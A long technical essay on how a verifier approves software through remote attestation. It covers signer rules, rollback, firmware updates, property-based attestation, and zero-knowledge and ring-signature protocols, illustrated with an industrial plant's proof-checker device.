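Signed files in Linux provide the loosest form of approval, because the standard IMA signature covers a file's contents but not its name, product or version. If the verifier checks only that Fedora has signed the file at the checker's path, an attacker could put another signed Fedora program there, or an old version of the checker. To prevent this, the verifier can also refuse particular hashes. Imamura describes policies for the IMA log that deny specific combinations of path and hash, for example to exclude library versions with severe vulnerabilities. The operator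 then maintains a list of bad versions, which is shorter than a list of good ones but protects only against known faults.

| Mechanism | Where the signature is checked | How the product is identified | How old releases are refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGX signer identity | In the processor, as the program loads | Signed product number | The verifier sets a minimum security version |
| TPM PolicyAuthorize | In the TPM, before it releases a key | Signed label and register value | A counter in the TPM, if the signed policy includes one |
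| Linux file signatures | In the kernel or at the verifier | The signature does not identify it | A separate list of refused hashes |

### Careless and coerced signers

An exact allowlist with three hashes accepts only three files, while a signer rule accepts every file that anyone with access to K ever signs, including files that don't exist yet. With a signer rule, the operator therefore has to trust the developers to judge future releases well, keep their key secure, and number releases carefully.

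If the developers forget to raise the security version in C3, the operator has no minimum that accepts C3 and refuses C2. If they raise it for every release, even harmless updates force all the sites to move at once. A single minimum also cannot always separate faulty releases from sound ones. If C2 had introduced the bug and C1 were sound, a minimum of 2 would refuse both.

A careless developer might also sign a test build that accepts every proof, perhaps to test the rest of the device. Under a signer rule, anyone who obtains that build can run it on the plant's device and pass attestation. The build would fail attestation against an exact list unless somebody had approved it.

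A signer can also be pressured into signing software. In February 2016, a US court ordered Apple to help investigators open a locked iPhone by supplying specially signed software that removed the limits on guessing its passcode. Apple refused, and the government dropped the case after finding another way to unlock the phone. Had Apple complied, the phone would have accepted the software as genuine, because it trusted anything Apple signed. A check against a list of exact hashes would not have accepted a new file just because it was signed, though whoever maintains the list can be pressured too.

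The operator can reduce these risks by requiring proof that each release is in a public log, so that a special version made for one plant would be visible there. CoRIM manifests can also carry several signatures, and a verifier's policy can require more than one. Requiring signatures from both the developer and an independent reviewer would protect against a mistake or a stolen key on either side.

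If the developers hold K, the operator has delegated the decision to them. If the operator holds K and signs only releases that its staff have evaluated, the rule accepts the same programs as an exact list. The rule is then mainly a convenient way to deliver approvals to devices, particularly for sealed keys. The operator still has to review each release, so it loses the speed of automatic acceptance.

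### Rollback

An attacker who cannot forge a new release may still be able to restore an old one. Birkholz and colleagues treat reversing a security-relevant change as an attack, so the CoRIM draft forbids lowering a security version number. If the verifier requires security version 2, a device that returns to C2 fails attestation.

This protects the plant only while the controller checks with the verifier. If the device unseals its own signing key when it starts, and the controller accepts any permission signed with that key, then C2 can issue permissions after a rollback without attesting again. The TPM counter prevents this by denying C2 the key.

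A counter that cannot go down also prevents legitimate rollbacks. If C3 crashes on the plant's data after the device has raised its counter, the operator cannot return to C2, even temporarily. When a release only adds features, it makes sense to run it for a while before raising the counter. When a release repairs a soundness flaw, the operator should withdraw C2 at the verifier immediately, but can still wait to raise the device's counter until C3 has started successfully.

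An attacker can also roll back data. Suppose the device keeps a library of proved facts on an encrypted disk, and the operator removes a false theorem that C2 accepted. Someone with control of the disk can later restore an older encrypted copy that still contains the theorem, without needing to read it. The device is still running C3, so the measurement matches and the old copy decrypts correctly. Galanou and colleagues explicitly leave such attacks out of scope. The device can detect them by storing a version number with the library and comparing it with a TPM counter, or by asking the operator's server for the latest version before each use.

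The verifier's allowlist needs the same protection. If the verifier's server fails in August and an administrator restores a backup from June, C1 and C2 will be on the list again. Expiry dates limit the damage, since a weekly tag list from June would have expired. The administrator should also fetch the current revocations before letting the verifier approve any device.

### After a hardware security update

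The operator may also have to renew approvals when the checker has not changed. When a processor maker fixes a flaw in its TEE, evidence from unpatched machines becomes less trustworthy, because an attacker could have used the flaw to forge a report or steal the key that signs permissions.

Intel publishes signed tables of the hardware security versions that verifiers should treat as current. After a fix, it updates the tables, and a TDX machine that hasn't installed the new firmware gets the status OutOfDate instead of UpToDate. An updated machine needs a certificate for its new security level. With SEV-SNP, a firmware update also changes the processor's signing key, so the verifier has to fetch a new certificate from AMD. If the verifier relies on a stored copy of the old certificate, it will reject the updated machine.

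The operator could handle such an update as follows:

1. Install the new firmware, and approve new reference values for any measurement that covers it.
2. Obtain the new hardware certificate and check the device's status.
3. Raise the minimum hardware version at the verifier.
4. Attest the device again, and give the checker a new signing key.
5. Stop accepting the old signing key, which may have leaked before the repair.

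An operator that rents machines has less control over the first step. In *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX*, the system's strict policy required the status UpToDate, but the rented cloud machine reported OutOfDate. Li, Ma and Yan changed the policy to accept that status for their experiments. They still checked the signature, the certificates and their revocation, and still required debugging to be off. The exception was reasonable for a test, and they disclosed it. A plant under pressure to resume production might make the same exception and forget to remove it.

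Once an attacker has extracted the secret behind a processor's signing keys, as researchers did with early SEV-SNP processors, the operator has to stop accepting that processor's reports and replace the machine. Updating the firmware or raising the minimum version does not help.

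## How does a trusted translator turn a configuration into a property?

Allowlists, signed manifests and signer rules all specify which programs the controller should accept. But the controller only needs a checker that rejects invalid proofs, and several different programs might meet that need. In property-based attestation, someone the controller trusts works out beforehand which configurations have the required property. The controller then checks only whether the device has one of those configurations.

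In 2004, Sadeghi and Stüble published a design for this in *Property-based Attestation for Computing Platforms*, and Poritz, Schunter and colleagues at IBM published another in *Property Attestation*.

### The complaint about hashes

Sadeghi and Stüble worried about competition as well as security. Suppose a film distributor sends films only to computers that will enforce its copying rules. To treat everyone fairly, it would have to examine every operating system at every patch level, which is impossible. It would instead approve a few popular configurations and refuse the rest, including Linux machines that protect the films just as well. They noted that many banks already offered software for only one operating system, and they feared attestation would make it impossible to use an alternative.

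Sealing raises the same concern, because a vendor could seal documents to its own word processor so that a rival's program could never open them. Bechtold (2005) writes in *Property-based Sealing* that Ross Anderson and, to some extent, Seth Schoen had repeatedly warned that sealing could complicate updates and so lock consumers into particular vendors.

The plant's operator chooses its own checker, so this matters only if someone else restricts that choice. For example, an insurer might cover the plant only if it runs one vendor's checker, because that is the only one the insurer's experts have examined.

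### What counts as a property

Sadeghi and Stüble informally define a platform's property as something that "describes an aspect of the behavior of that platform" with respect to certain requirements. Their examples include keeping processes strictly separate and having built-in measures that comply with privacy laws. Two machines with different hashes can have the same property.

Ideally, a component in the machine would inspect the configuration and determine its properties. Sadeghi and Stüble list eight requirements for attestation based on such a component:

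| Requirement | What it demands |
|---|---|
| Security | The component attests only certified configurations |
| Accountability | Others can detect misbehaviour by the certifier |
| Revocation | The certifier can withdraw approval, for example from a broken type of TPM |
| Non-discrimination | The party asking cannot favour particular configurations or learn which one the machine has |
| Unlinkability | The party asking cannot connect two attestation sessions |
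| Availability | Sealed data stays accessible when the configuration changes but its properties do not |
| Privacy | Users control which properties their machines attest |
| Low complexity | Any additions to the hardware stay simple and cheap |

These requirements suit a consumer's computer better than the plant's device. The plant has no use for unlinkability, since the controller must know that the evidence comes from the device that signs the permissions. Some of the requirements also conflict. If outsiders cannot learn which configuration a machine has, they will find it harder to notice that the certifier approved a bad one.

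Sadeghi and Stüble concede that determining properties automatically is difficult, if not impossible, in practice. They therefore have a trusted third party evaluate each configuration in advance and sign the result.

### Checking a property certificate

They write such a property certificate as

cert(sk_TTP, S0, P)

sk_TTP is the trusted third party's private signing key, S0 is a configuration expressed as hashes, and P is the property. For the plant, P could be "accepts only valid proofs in logic L", where L is the system of rules the checker implements. An independent laboratory, the certifier, examines the device's firmware, kernel and library together with C1, and signs a certificate linking P to the register values this combination produces.

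The attestation then goes as follows:

1. The verifier sends a nonce and asks for property P.
2. The TPM signs the measured configuration together with the nonce.
3. The device sends this quote and its property certificate.
4. The verifier checks that the quote's signature comes from a genuine TPM.
5. It checks that the certificate's signature comes from a certifier it accepts.
6. It checks that the certified configuration equals the measured one.
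7. It checks that the certified property is the one it requested.
8. It checks that the nonce in the quote is the one it sent.

The two comparisons stop a device from using the wrong certificate. If the verifier did not compare the configurations, a device with a tampered checker could present C1's genuine certificate. If it did not compare the properties, it would accept a certificate for a different property, such as disk encryption.

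Comparing the two configurations is ordinary binary attestation, except that the reference value comes with the device rather than from the verifier's own list. When C3 comes out, the certifier signs a new certificate and the device presents it. The verifier's policy still consists of one property and one certifier's public key, so nobody at the plant has to add a hash.

### Where the translation happens

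In this version the verifier sees the exact configuration. Sadeghi and Stüble want to hide it, so they consider letting something other than the verifier check the certificate.

The security chip, or TPM, could do the translation. It would receive the requested property, the certifier's public key, the certificate and the nonce. If the certificate matched the configuration in its registers, the TPM would sign only the property and the nonce. This adds no new party to trust, since everyone already relies on the TPM, but it requires a more complicated and expensive chip.

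A trusted service on the device could do the same with an existing TPM. The certifier first checks the service's configuration by ordinary attestation, then certifies a signing key that only the service can use. From then on, the service looks for a suitable certificate and signs the nonce with this key. An attacker who controls the operating system can also control the service, so Sadeghi and Stüble assume that the service runs on a very small security kernel. They consider the ordinary operating systems of the time unsuitable.

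In 2007, Ulrich Kühn, Marcel Selhorst and Christian Stüble described an implementation for commonly available hardware and software in which the bootloader does the translation. It measures the operating system it is about to start, finds a matching property certificate, and extends a TPM register with a value that represents the property. An unmodified TPM can then quote this register or seal data to it. For the plant, the translation would also have to cover the checker, which loads later.

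The IBM design uses a separate program called a verification proxy. The verifier sends the proxy a nonce and a trust policy, which lists the keys of the certifiers it accepts. The proxy gets a quote and a measurement log from the device, reconstructs the configuration and looks up the certificates for its components. It then sends the verifier a signed list of the properties it could establish. Poritz and colleagues add that the proxy should not confirm any property unless the device measures everything up to the applications.

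The device's owner has to trust the proxy to keep the configuration secret, and the verifier has to trust it to translate correctly. The proxy can run on a dedicated machine, such as a company's firewall, or in an isolated compartment of the device itself. In either case, the verifier checks the proxy by binary attestation. Poritz and colleagues expect this to be manageable because the proxy would have only a few approved configurations.

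| Who translates | What the relying party's side receives | What it has to trust besides the TPM and the certifier | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own verifier | The quote and the certificate | Nothing more | The exact configuration is visible |
| The security chip | A property signed by the chip | Nothing more | Needs a new, more complex chip |
| A service on the device | A property signed by the service | The service and the kernel beneath it | Updates to either need approval too |
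| The bootloader | A quote of a register that represents the property | The bootloader | Does not cover programs that load later |
| The certifier, online | An answer signed by the certifier | Nothing more | The certifier must respond to every request |
| A verification proxy | A list of properties signed by the proxy | The proxy | No attestation while the proxy is down |

The plant's operator already knows what its device runs, so it gains nothing by hiding the configuration from its own verifier. Having the verifier check the certificates avoids the need for new hardware or another trusted program.

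### The list that remains

Someone still has to keep an allowlist of hashes, but now the certifier does it instead of the plant. After the certifier approves C1 and C2, its list contains two configurations with property P. When it certifies C3 and revokes the other two, the list again has one valid entry.

Recent work has kept this arrangement. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier that obtains the reference values for a property from a trusted authority and concludes that the property holds if the device's measurement is among them. *Empowering Data Centers for Next Generation Trusted Computing* (2022) proposes attesting properties of specialised processors, such as a disabled debugging port, and the user can keep a list of permitted values supplied by the hardware vendor.

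Moving the list can still save work. If 40 plants use the same checker and each evaluates all three releases itself, they carry out 120 evaluations, while a shared certifier would carry out only three. This saving comes from sharing the evaluations, not from using properties, because the plants could get the same saving by subscribing to a signed list of approved hashes.

Properties have a clearer advantage when several programs are suitable. Nanoda, con-leche and the official Lean kernel come from different codebases but are all meant to check the same logic. If the certifier signs P for all three, a plant can switch between them without changing the controller's policy, which a signer rule for one product would not allow.

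Like an approved hash, a certificate no longer matches the device's configuration if a security patch changes even one measured byte of the operating-system kernel. In the earlier example of five components with four versions each, a certifier would need to sign 1,024 certificates to cover every whole configuration. Poritz and colleagues let certifiers sign statements about individual components instead, which reduces the number to 20. But someone then has to show that the components still have the required property when they run together.

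### Passing sealed keys to the next release

C3 cannot access a key sealed to C2's configuration, even if both have a certificate for P. *Secure Data Management in Trusted Computing*, by Kühn, Kursawe and colleagues, proposes three ways to pass the key on.

With existing TPMs, an update manager on the device can reseal the key before the update, as described earlier. It first checks a trusted party's certificate that the old and new configurations offer the same security properties.

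They also propose a new TPM command. A certification authority signs a pair of configurations (Si, Sj) to certify that they offer the same security properties. Given this update certificate and data sealed to Si, the TPM would:

1. verify the authority's signature;
2. check that this is the authority chosen when the sealing key was created;
3. check that the data was sealed to Si;
4. seal the data to Sj instead.

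The old software does not have to be running, so the owner can also move data that the current configuration cannot open. But if a device is allowed to update directly from any release to any later one, ten releases require 45 update certificates.

Property-based sealing reduces this to ten. The owner seals the data to a made-up configuration S*, a fixed random value that represents the property. For every real configuration Sj with that property, the authority signs a certificate for the pair (S*, Sj). The TPM uses this certificate to produce a copy sealed to Sj, which the device can open. The stored original remains sealed to S*, so the next update needs only a certificate for the new release.

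TPM 2.0 has no such command, but PolicyAuthorize can achieve much the same result. In the earlier formula, K would be the certifier's public key and the label r would name the property instead of a product. The certifier would sign a policy for each configuration that has the property.

Passing a key from C2 to C3 because they supposedly share property P is risky for the plant, since C2 never had P. Giving C3 a new signing key is still safer.

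### Vague properties

The certifier and the operator may understand a property differently. Suppose C2 implements the rules of L correctly but has a memory bug that lets a malformed file alter the running program. A certifier who looked only at the algorithm might sign the property "accepts only valid proofs in logic L". The operator would think the property described the running program, and it would be false.

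This problem is worse for broader properties. One example from Poritz and colleagues is the property that a server farm is highly likely to be available around the clock. A certificate for this means little unless it gives the probability and the period. Nagarajan and Varadharajan, in *Modelling Dynamic Trust with Property Based Attestation in Trusted Platforms*, warn that ambiguities can reduce the trust that attested properties deserve.

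Kühn and colleagues also acknowledge that the exact meaning of a property is hard to define, and that different parties may want slightly different ones. They propose certifying as little as possible. A content provider sends its own small program, a policy checker, along with the content, and the certifier vouches only that the device's trusted software will run this program securely. The content provider expresses its more complicated requirements in code, so the two sides don't need a common vocabulary for them.

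A proof checker is an unusually good candidate for a precise property. The certificate could state that whenever the program accepts a file as a proof of statement s from axioms A, s follows from A by the rules of L. This covers memory bugs as well as errors in the algorithm. The operator needs separate evidence, perhaps as further properties, that A is consistent, that the device translated the plant's safety rules correctly, and that the device signs permissions only after the checker accepts.

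### Mistaken certificates

A precise statement can also be wrong. If the certifier misses the soundness bug and signs P for C2, the device passes every check while running a faulty checker, and an allowlist would have the same problem.

Anyone with a copy of C2 and a proof of False that C2 accepts can show that a precise certificate is wrong, whereas a bare hash on an allowlist contains no claim to refute. Being able to refute a certificate helps with accountability, although a refutation does not show whether the certifier was careless or missed a difficult bug.

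As Imamura points out, a certificate also doesn't prove that any inspection took place, only that the third party signed it. In Imamura's alternative, a publicly inspectable audit program runs in a TEE, and the hardware signs the program's verdict together with the hash of the audited source code. An attestable build then links that source code to the finished binary. Together, the signed verdict and the build give the verifier evidence that a particular audit took place.

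This evidence also has limits. A developer could run 20 audits and present only the favourable one, so Imamura recommends that the relying party specify the required audit settings. If the TEE's manufacturer revokes the firmware version the audit ran on, someone has to repeat the audit on repaired hardware. An audit of the application may also not cover a library that somebody later replaces on the device.

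Most importantly, the verdict is only as reliable as the audit. Imamura's prototype audits Python scripts with a syntax check and a security scanner, and these checks could not establish that a proof checker is sound.

### Late revocation

Suppose the certifier renews its certificates on the first of each month and they expire at the end of the month. If the developers announce the soundness bug on 13 July, C2's certificate will stay valid for another 18 days. The verifier therefore has to check for revocations, or the certifier has to issue certificates that expire much sooner. Sadeghi and Stüble call short validity periods a simple but unsatisfying solution. They also note that if the chip does the translation, it needs extra support so that the other party can recognise a revoked certificate.

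Hiding the configuration makes a slow certifier more dangerous. An operator that sees hashes can read the announcement and block C1 and C2 within minutes, but one that receives only "P holds" cannot tell C2 from C3. Until the certifier acts, that operator can only accept both or reject every device that relies on this certifier for P.

The operator can avoid this by having its verifier receive both the hash and the certificate. The verifier would require a certificate for P and also check the hash against the operator's own short list of refused configurations. This gives up some of the privacy that Sadeghi and Stüble wanted, but for a device the operator owns, that seems a small loss compared with being able to block a faulty checker immediately.

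### Properties of parts and of the whole

Certifying components separately requires far fewer certificates, but a property can fail to hold when the components run together. Suppose the certifier tests C3 with a new version of its arithmetic library and signs P for C3 alone. Another certifier confirms that an older version of the library has no known memory bugs, but that version sometimes calculates large numbers incorrectly. Because C3 relies on those calculations, the combination accepts false proofs, even though both certificates can be accurate.

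The certifier can prevent this by stating its assumptions. The certificate for C3 would then link the checker to P only if the library performs arithmetic correctly, and the verifier would also require a certificate for that property of the library. Similar conditions would cover the kernel's separation of processes and the checker's startup settings.

This works as long as the certifier thinks of every condition. The 2026 bug in Lean's memory counter showed that a checker can depend on runtime details that few people would have thought to list. Certifying the complete configuration covers such interactions if the evaluators look for them. This is practical for a single-purpose device with a handful of tested software bundles, which needs only one certificate per bundle.

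### Certifiers with an interest in the result

Poritz and colleagues allow manufacturers to certify their own products and owners to certify the code on their own machines. The checker's developers may understand C2 better than anyone, but they could lose sales if they admitted it lacked property P. An outside laboratory has a similar conflict of interest if the developers pay for its evaluations.

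A certifier can also be too cautious. If it earns a fixed fee and may be liable for mistakes, it has little reason to approve an urgent repair quickly.

The relying party can at least choose its certifiers. In one of Sadeghi and Stüble's protocols, it sends a list of the certifiers it accepts with its request. Sadeghi and Stüble also suggest that consumers and content providers could define standard sets of properties together, and that a government authority could act as certifier. The plant could require certificates from two laboratories, one chosen by the checker's developers and the other by the plant's insurer. This would reduce the risk of a biased or careless approval but cause more delay.

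Rivals can still be excluded when software is approved by property. A small developer may be unable to pay for an evaluation, or the certifier may not want to do one. Sadeghi and Stüble note that if a certifier publishes the configurations that have each property, a content provider could demand properties that a disliked rival lacks. They suggest keeping these lists secret, but outsiders would then find it harder to check the certifier's work.

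### Deployment since 2004

Bechtold wondered in a Stanford blog post, *Property-based Remote Attestation*, whether any of these proposals would get beyond "pure research papers". Two decades later, most of the published work is still designs and prototypes.

In *Analysis and evaluation of property-based NAC policies within the context of TNC*, Cebrián Benito (2009) studied whether a company could admit computers to its network based on their properties. He notes that most earlier proposals left it to a third party to determine these properties. The network-access system used in the project did not yet fully support TPMs, so it could not detect a computer that misreported its state.

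The 2026 work is more advanced but still experimental. Chantasantitam and colleagues built a prototype on Intel TDX and an Nvidia H100 processor to attest facts about large AI models, such as how they were trained or evaluated. The prototype added less than 11% to the running time of common operations. Imamura's audit system is a proof of concept.

The work and expense of certification probably explain much of this. A certifier has to evaluate every release, answer for mistakes and respond quickly to new bugs, and somebody has to pay for it. For companies that control both ends of the attestation, a list of hashes is often good enough. Poritz and colleagues themselves considered binary attestation practical for company networks with only a few configurations.

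Google's Play Integrity service already does something similar. It lets an Android app's developer check whether a phone is a genuine device that Google has certified, without giving the developer hashes of the phone's software. Google is both certifier and translator, although it also develops Android and sells phones. The developers of GrapheneOS, a version of Android designed for security, have complained that apps using this check reject their system because Google has not certified it, however secure it may be.

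## Can a device prove a property without revealing its configuration?

The plant's operator has no reason to hide its device's software from its own verifier, but it may also have to convince other companies. Suppose the plant draws hydrogen from a pipeline that also serves its competitors. The pipeline company will act on the device's permission to open a shared valve only if the device runs a sound proof checker. The operator is willing to prove this but doesn't want to reveal which checker it uses.

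A device can use cryptography to prove that its measured configuration has a property certificate, or is on an agreed list, without revealing anything else about the configuration. The proofs are efficient enough for many uses. The harder problem is deciding what the pipeline company should do when somebody later finds a fault in one of the versions it cannot see.

### Why owners hide configurations and verifiers object

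Sadeghi and Stüble wanted to hide configurations mainly to stop companies from refusing a rival's software. An exact hash can also help attackers identify vulnerable software. After the Collatz bug became public in July 2026, anyone who saw a device report the hash of an older Lean kernel would have known that the kernel was open to a published exploit.

Trade secrets are another reason to hide a configuration. A measurement log can list hundreds of programs, and on a shared server it mixes entries from different customers' containers. *Remote Attestation with Constrained Disclosure* (2023) proposes a way to reveal only selected entries and prove that they belong to the signed log. The plant's device could then show the entry for its checker and withhold the rest. But a withheld entry might belong to a malicious program, so the pipeline company would also need assurance that the hidden programs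 cannot interfere with the checker.

The pipeline company has reasons to object to hiding any of the configuration. If it doesn't know which version is running, it cannot look that version up in a vulnerability database or test a copy itself. After an accident, it may also want to know exactly which program approved the action.

### Commitments, zero-knowledge proofs and ring signatures

A commitment lets someone fix a value now and reveal it later. Suppose Alice and Bob want to toss a coin by telephone. Alice chooses heads or tails, adds a long random number, and sends Bob the hash of both. Bob then guesses, and Alice reveals both so that he can check the hash. The commitment is hiding, because Bob cannot learn the choice from the hash, and binding, because Alice cannot change it after hearing the guess.

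Without the random number, Bob could hash "heads" and "tails" and see which one matched. A plain hash of a device's configuration has the same weakness, because a verifier could compare it with the hashes of all known releases.

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing why. Suppose Alice wants to convince a colour-blind friend that two balls have different colours. The friend hides the balls, chooses whether to swap them, and then asks Alice if they were swapped. If the balls looked the same to Alice, she would have to guess, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. The friend becomes convinced that the balls differ but never learns their colours.

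*Confidential Computing Proofs*, by Russinovich, Fournet and colleagues, gives a more practical example. A woman wants to rent a sailboat from an owner who requires a licence, enough money and a minimum age of 30. She wants to prove that she qualifies without revealing her identity or bank balance. The person giving such a proof can avoid a long exchange of questions by computing the questions from a hash of the earlier part of the proof, and anyone can check the result later.

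A ring signature shows that one member of a group signed a message, but not which member. For example, one of a company's five directors could use all five public keys to sign a warning to a regulator, who would know only that a director had signed it. Rivest, Shamir and Kalai point out in *How to Leak a Secret* that the signer doesn't need the others' consent, and that there is no group manager or revocation procedure. These features suit a whistleblower but are worrying in a safety device.

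### Hiding the certificate

Chen, Landfermann and colleagues (2006), in *A Protocol for Property-Based Attestation*, keep the certifier but hide which configuration the certificate covers. The certifier examines a configuration x and signs it together with a property P, as in ordinary property-based attestation. It can then go offline. The attestation proceeds as follows:

1. The pipeline company's verifier sends a nonce.
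2. The device's TPM chooses a random number r and computes a commitment to the configuration in its registers: com = g^x · h^r mod p. Here p is a large prime, and g and h are fixed public numbers.
3. The TPM signs com together with the verifier's nonce and a nonce of its own. It gives the signature, com and r to the host, meaning the rest of the device.
4. The host disguises the certificate by mixing in another random number.
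5. The host produces a zero-knowledge proof that it knows a configuration which the certifier signed together with P, and that com contains the same configuration.
6. The verifier checks the TPM's signature and the proof, using the certifier's public key, P and the nonces.

The host cannot substitute an approved configuration for the real one, because the TPM made and signed the commitment. The verifier never sees x, r or the original certificate.

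The disguise in step 4 depends on a special kind of signature. A certificate consists of three numbers (A, e, v) that satisfy

Z = A^e · R₀^x · R₁^P · S^v mod N

where Z, R₀, R₁, S and N make up the certifier's public key. The host picks a random w, then replaces A with A · S^w and v with v − e·w. This adds a factor of S^(ew) and another of S^(−ew), which cancel out, so the new certificate is also valid. If the host sent the same A each time, the verifier could recognise a certificate it had seen before.

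Chen and colleagues prove that nobody can produce a valid attestation without a genuine TPM in a certified configuration, and that the verifier cannot work out which certified configuration it is. They assume that the discrete logarithm problem (finding the exponent k from g and g^k mod p) and the strong RSA problem (which is related to factoring large numbers) are hard. They also treat the hash function's outputs as truly random, a common idealisation.

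The owner has to trust the host to keep the secret, since malicious software could send x to the pipeline company. Even an honest host may reveal the secret through its behaviour. Chen and colleagues mention tools that can identify an operating system over a network. Similarly, anyone who can submit proofs to a proof checker can narrow down its version by trying a proof that only certain versions accept.

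### Excluding a faulty version unseen

Suppose somebody finds a soundness bug in configuration b. The pipeline company knows the hash of b but not whether the plant uses it. The 2006 protocol includes a check for whether the plant uses b.

Both sides divide the commitment by g^b. If the device runs b, this leaves exactly h^r. Otherwise it leaves h^r multiplied by some other power of g. The host cannot reveal h^r, because the verifier could then test every known release. Instead, it chooses a random number β and sends

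D = g^((b − x)β) mod p

with a zero-knowledge proof that it computed D correctly. If x equals b, the exponent is zero and D is 1, so the verifier rejects the device. For any other configuration, D looks like a random number. The host needs one such number for each excluded version, so the work grows in proportion to the length of the exclusion list.

The plant and the pipeline company can agree on the exclusion list without the certifier, so the pipeline company can exclude b as soon as it reads the announcement.

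The pipeline company could also use the same check to uncover the plant's configuration. If there are 1,024 certified configurations, it could declare half of them faulty and see whether the plant still passes. Repeating this with half of the remaining candidates each time would identify the configuration in ten checks. The plant should therefore accept exclusions only for publicly documented faults.

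### Replacing the certifier with a list

The parties may have no certifier they both trust, or may not want one. In the protocol from *Property-Based Attestation without a Trusted Third Party* (Chen, Löhr and colleagues, 2008), they instead agree on a list of acceptable configurations, and the device proves that its own configuration is on the list.

In the protocol, the TPM makes and signs the same kind of commitment as before, and the host completes the proof with a ring signature. The TPM could instead search the list itself and sign only "yes" or "no", but it has little memory and would have to process the entire list.

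The trick is to turn every entry on the list into a public key. For each listed configuration x_j, both sides compute

y_j = com / g^(x_j) mod p

If x_j is the device's real configuration, then y_j equals h^r, and the host knows r and can use it as the private key for y_j. It knows no such exponent for any other entry. A ring signature with these n public keys therefore shows that the real configuration is on the list without revealing which entry it is.

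For an example with very small numbers, let p = 23, g = 3 and h = 2. The list contains nanoda, con-leche and the official Lean kernel, and their configurations have the "hashes" 4, 7 and 9. The device runs con-leche, and its TPM chooses r = 3.

1. The TPM computes com = 3^7 × 2^3 mod 23 = 16, signs it with the nonce, and gives r to the host.
2. Both sides compute the public keys, which are 9 for nanoda, 8 for con-leche and 6 for the official kernel. The host knows that 8 = 2^3.
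3. The host picks a random number, 7, and random "challenges" for the two other checkers, 2 for nanoda and 5 for the official kernel. It computes 2^7 × 9^2 × 6^5 mod 23 = 13.
4. It hashes 13 together with the nonce and the public keys. Suppose the result is 10.
5. The three challenges have to add up to 10, so con-leche's must be 3. The host uses its private key to compute the matching response, 7 − 3 × 3 = −2, which is 9 because exponents here wrap around at 11.
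6. It sends the response 9 and the challenges 2, 3 and 5.
7. The verifier computes 2^9 × 9^2 × 8^3 × 6^5 mod 23 and also gets 13. It hashes this value with the nonce and the public keys, gets 10, and confirms that 2 + 3 + 5 = 10.

The host can choose two of the challenges freely, but the hash determines the third. Only someone who knows the private key for one of the entries can respond to a challenge they did not choose. All three challenges look random to the verifier, so it cannot tell which one the hash determined.

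### What the 2008 protocol guarantees and costs

Chen and colleagues prove two theorems. The first concerns a device whose configuration is not on the list. After k runs of the protocol, an attacker's chance of making such a device pass is at most

k²/2^160 + ε_TPM + ε_ring + ε_log

The first term is the chance that a 160-bit nonce repeats, which would allow a replay. After a million runs, it is less than 1 in 10^36. The other terms are the chances of forging a TPM signature, forging a ring signature and solving the discrete logarithm problem. The ring signature again requires an idealised hash function.

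The second theorem is that the attestation does not reveal which entry on the list is the real one, even to an attacker with unlimited computing power. This holds because a suitable r exists for every entry, so the commitment is consistent with all of them.

The plant's secret is therefore better protected than the pipeline company's safety. Someone with a future quantum computer that could solve the discrete logarithm problem could make a device pass with an unlisted configuration, but still could not learn which configurations past devices had. For a safety device, it would be better if the stronger protection were against unlisted configurations.

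If the host knows a number t such that h = g^t, it can open the commitment as any configuration and pass every time. The parties therefore have to generate g and h so that nobody knows t.

The TPM's work does not depend on the length of the list. It computes two powers and one signature, only slightly more than for an ordinary quote. The host's and verifier's work grows with n:

| Configurations on the list | Numbers in the ring signature | Size at 20 bytes each | Powers the host computes | Powers the verifier computes |
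|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 80 bytes | 6 | 7 |
| 1,024 | 1,025 | 20.5 kilobytes | 2,048 | 2,049 |
| 9,864,101 | 9,864,102 | 197 megabytes | about 20 million | about 20 million |

The last row is the earlier case of ten patches applied in any order. An ordinary quote contains one hash however long the verifier's list is, so the explosion of versions is a bigger burden when the configuration is hidden. The 20-byte numbers were realistic in 2008, but a modern system would need larger ones. Half of the powers depend only on the list, so each side can compute them once and reuse them.

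Both protocols also need a TPM that can create and sign a commitment to its own registers. TPMs in 2008 had no command for this, although Chen and colleagues thought a firmware change would be enough to add one.

### What "without a trusted third party" leaves

The 2008 protocol removes the certifier who signs statements linking configurations to properties, so the two companies don't need to agree on an outside authority. Each can choose its own advisers. For example, the pipeline company might ask a university to evaluate the checkers while the plant relies on its own staff.

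But the protocol defines a property as membership of the agreed list. The device proves that its hash is one of n hashes, and the proof would still be valid if all n checkers were unsound. Somebody still has to judge every checker. Imamura writes that the protocol removes the trusted party "only at the protocol layer", because someone must be able to inspect the code. If a checker is proprietary, its developer may have to be trusted again.

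The parties also still have to trust the TPM and the startup measurements, as with an ordinary quote.

Agreeing on the list can undermine the plant's privacy. If the list has three entries, the pipeline company can guess correctly one time in three. It could also propose a list of 1,000 configurations and make up 999 of them, so the plant has to check that the entries are real. The company can learn more by comparing lists. If the device passes with a list of nanoda, con-leche and the official kernel, and later with a list of con-leche, con-ron and lean4lean, it must be running con-leche, unless the plant changed its checker in between. Chen and colleagues recommend a privacy policy that prevents the company from narrowing down the configuration this way.

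A longer list gives the plant more privacy but makes the pipeline company less safe. If the plant revealed its checker, the pipeline company would have to evaluate only that one. If the plant hides it among three, someone has to evaluate all three, and an attacker who controls the device can install the weakest one. If each checker independently has a 10% chance of containing an exploitable bug, the chance that at least one contains such a bug is 27% with three checkers and 65% with ten.

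### Measured proving times

Newer systems can prove much more general statements in zero knowledge. *ZEKRO* (2023) proposes a scheme in which a device proves to an untrusted verifier that its state is correct, without revealing the state. In *PIRANHAS* (2026), Hofmann, Lehwalder and colleagues built such a system and measured its speed. It uses zk-SNARKs, short zero-knowledge proofs that a computation gave a certain result.

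In this system, the manufacturer gives each device a secret key and computes in advance the device's correct responses to many future challenges. It commits to these responses, combines the commitments in a hash tree like that of a transparency log, and signs the root. When a challenge becomes public, the device computes its response and proves in zero knowledge that it matches a commitment in a tree whose root the manufacturer signed. The verifier needs only the manufacturer's public key and learns neither the device's identity nor its software state.

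| Hardware and proof software | Time to prove | Size of proof | Time to verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop, UltraHonk | 0.3 seconds | 14.5 kilobytes | 31 milliseconds |
| Laptop, Plonky2 | 1.3 seconds | 145 kilobytes | 2.7 milliseconds |
| Raspberry Pi 4 (a small, cheap computer), Plonky2 | 12.3 seconds | 145 kilobytes | 56 milliseconds |

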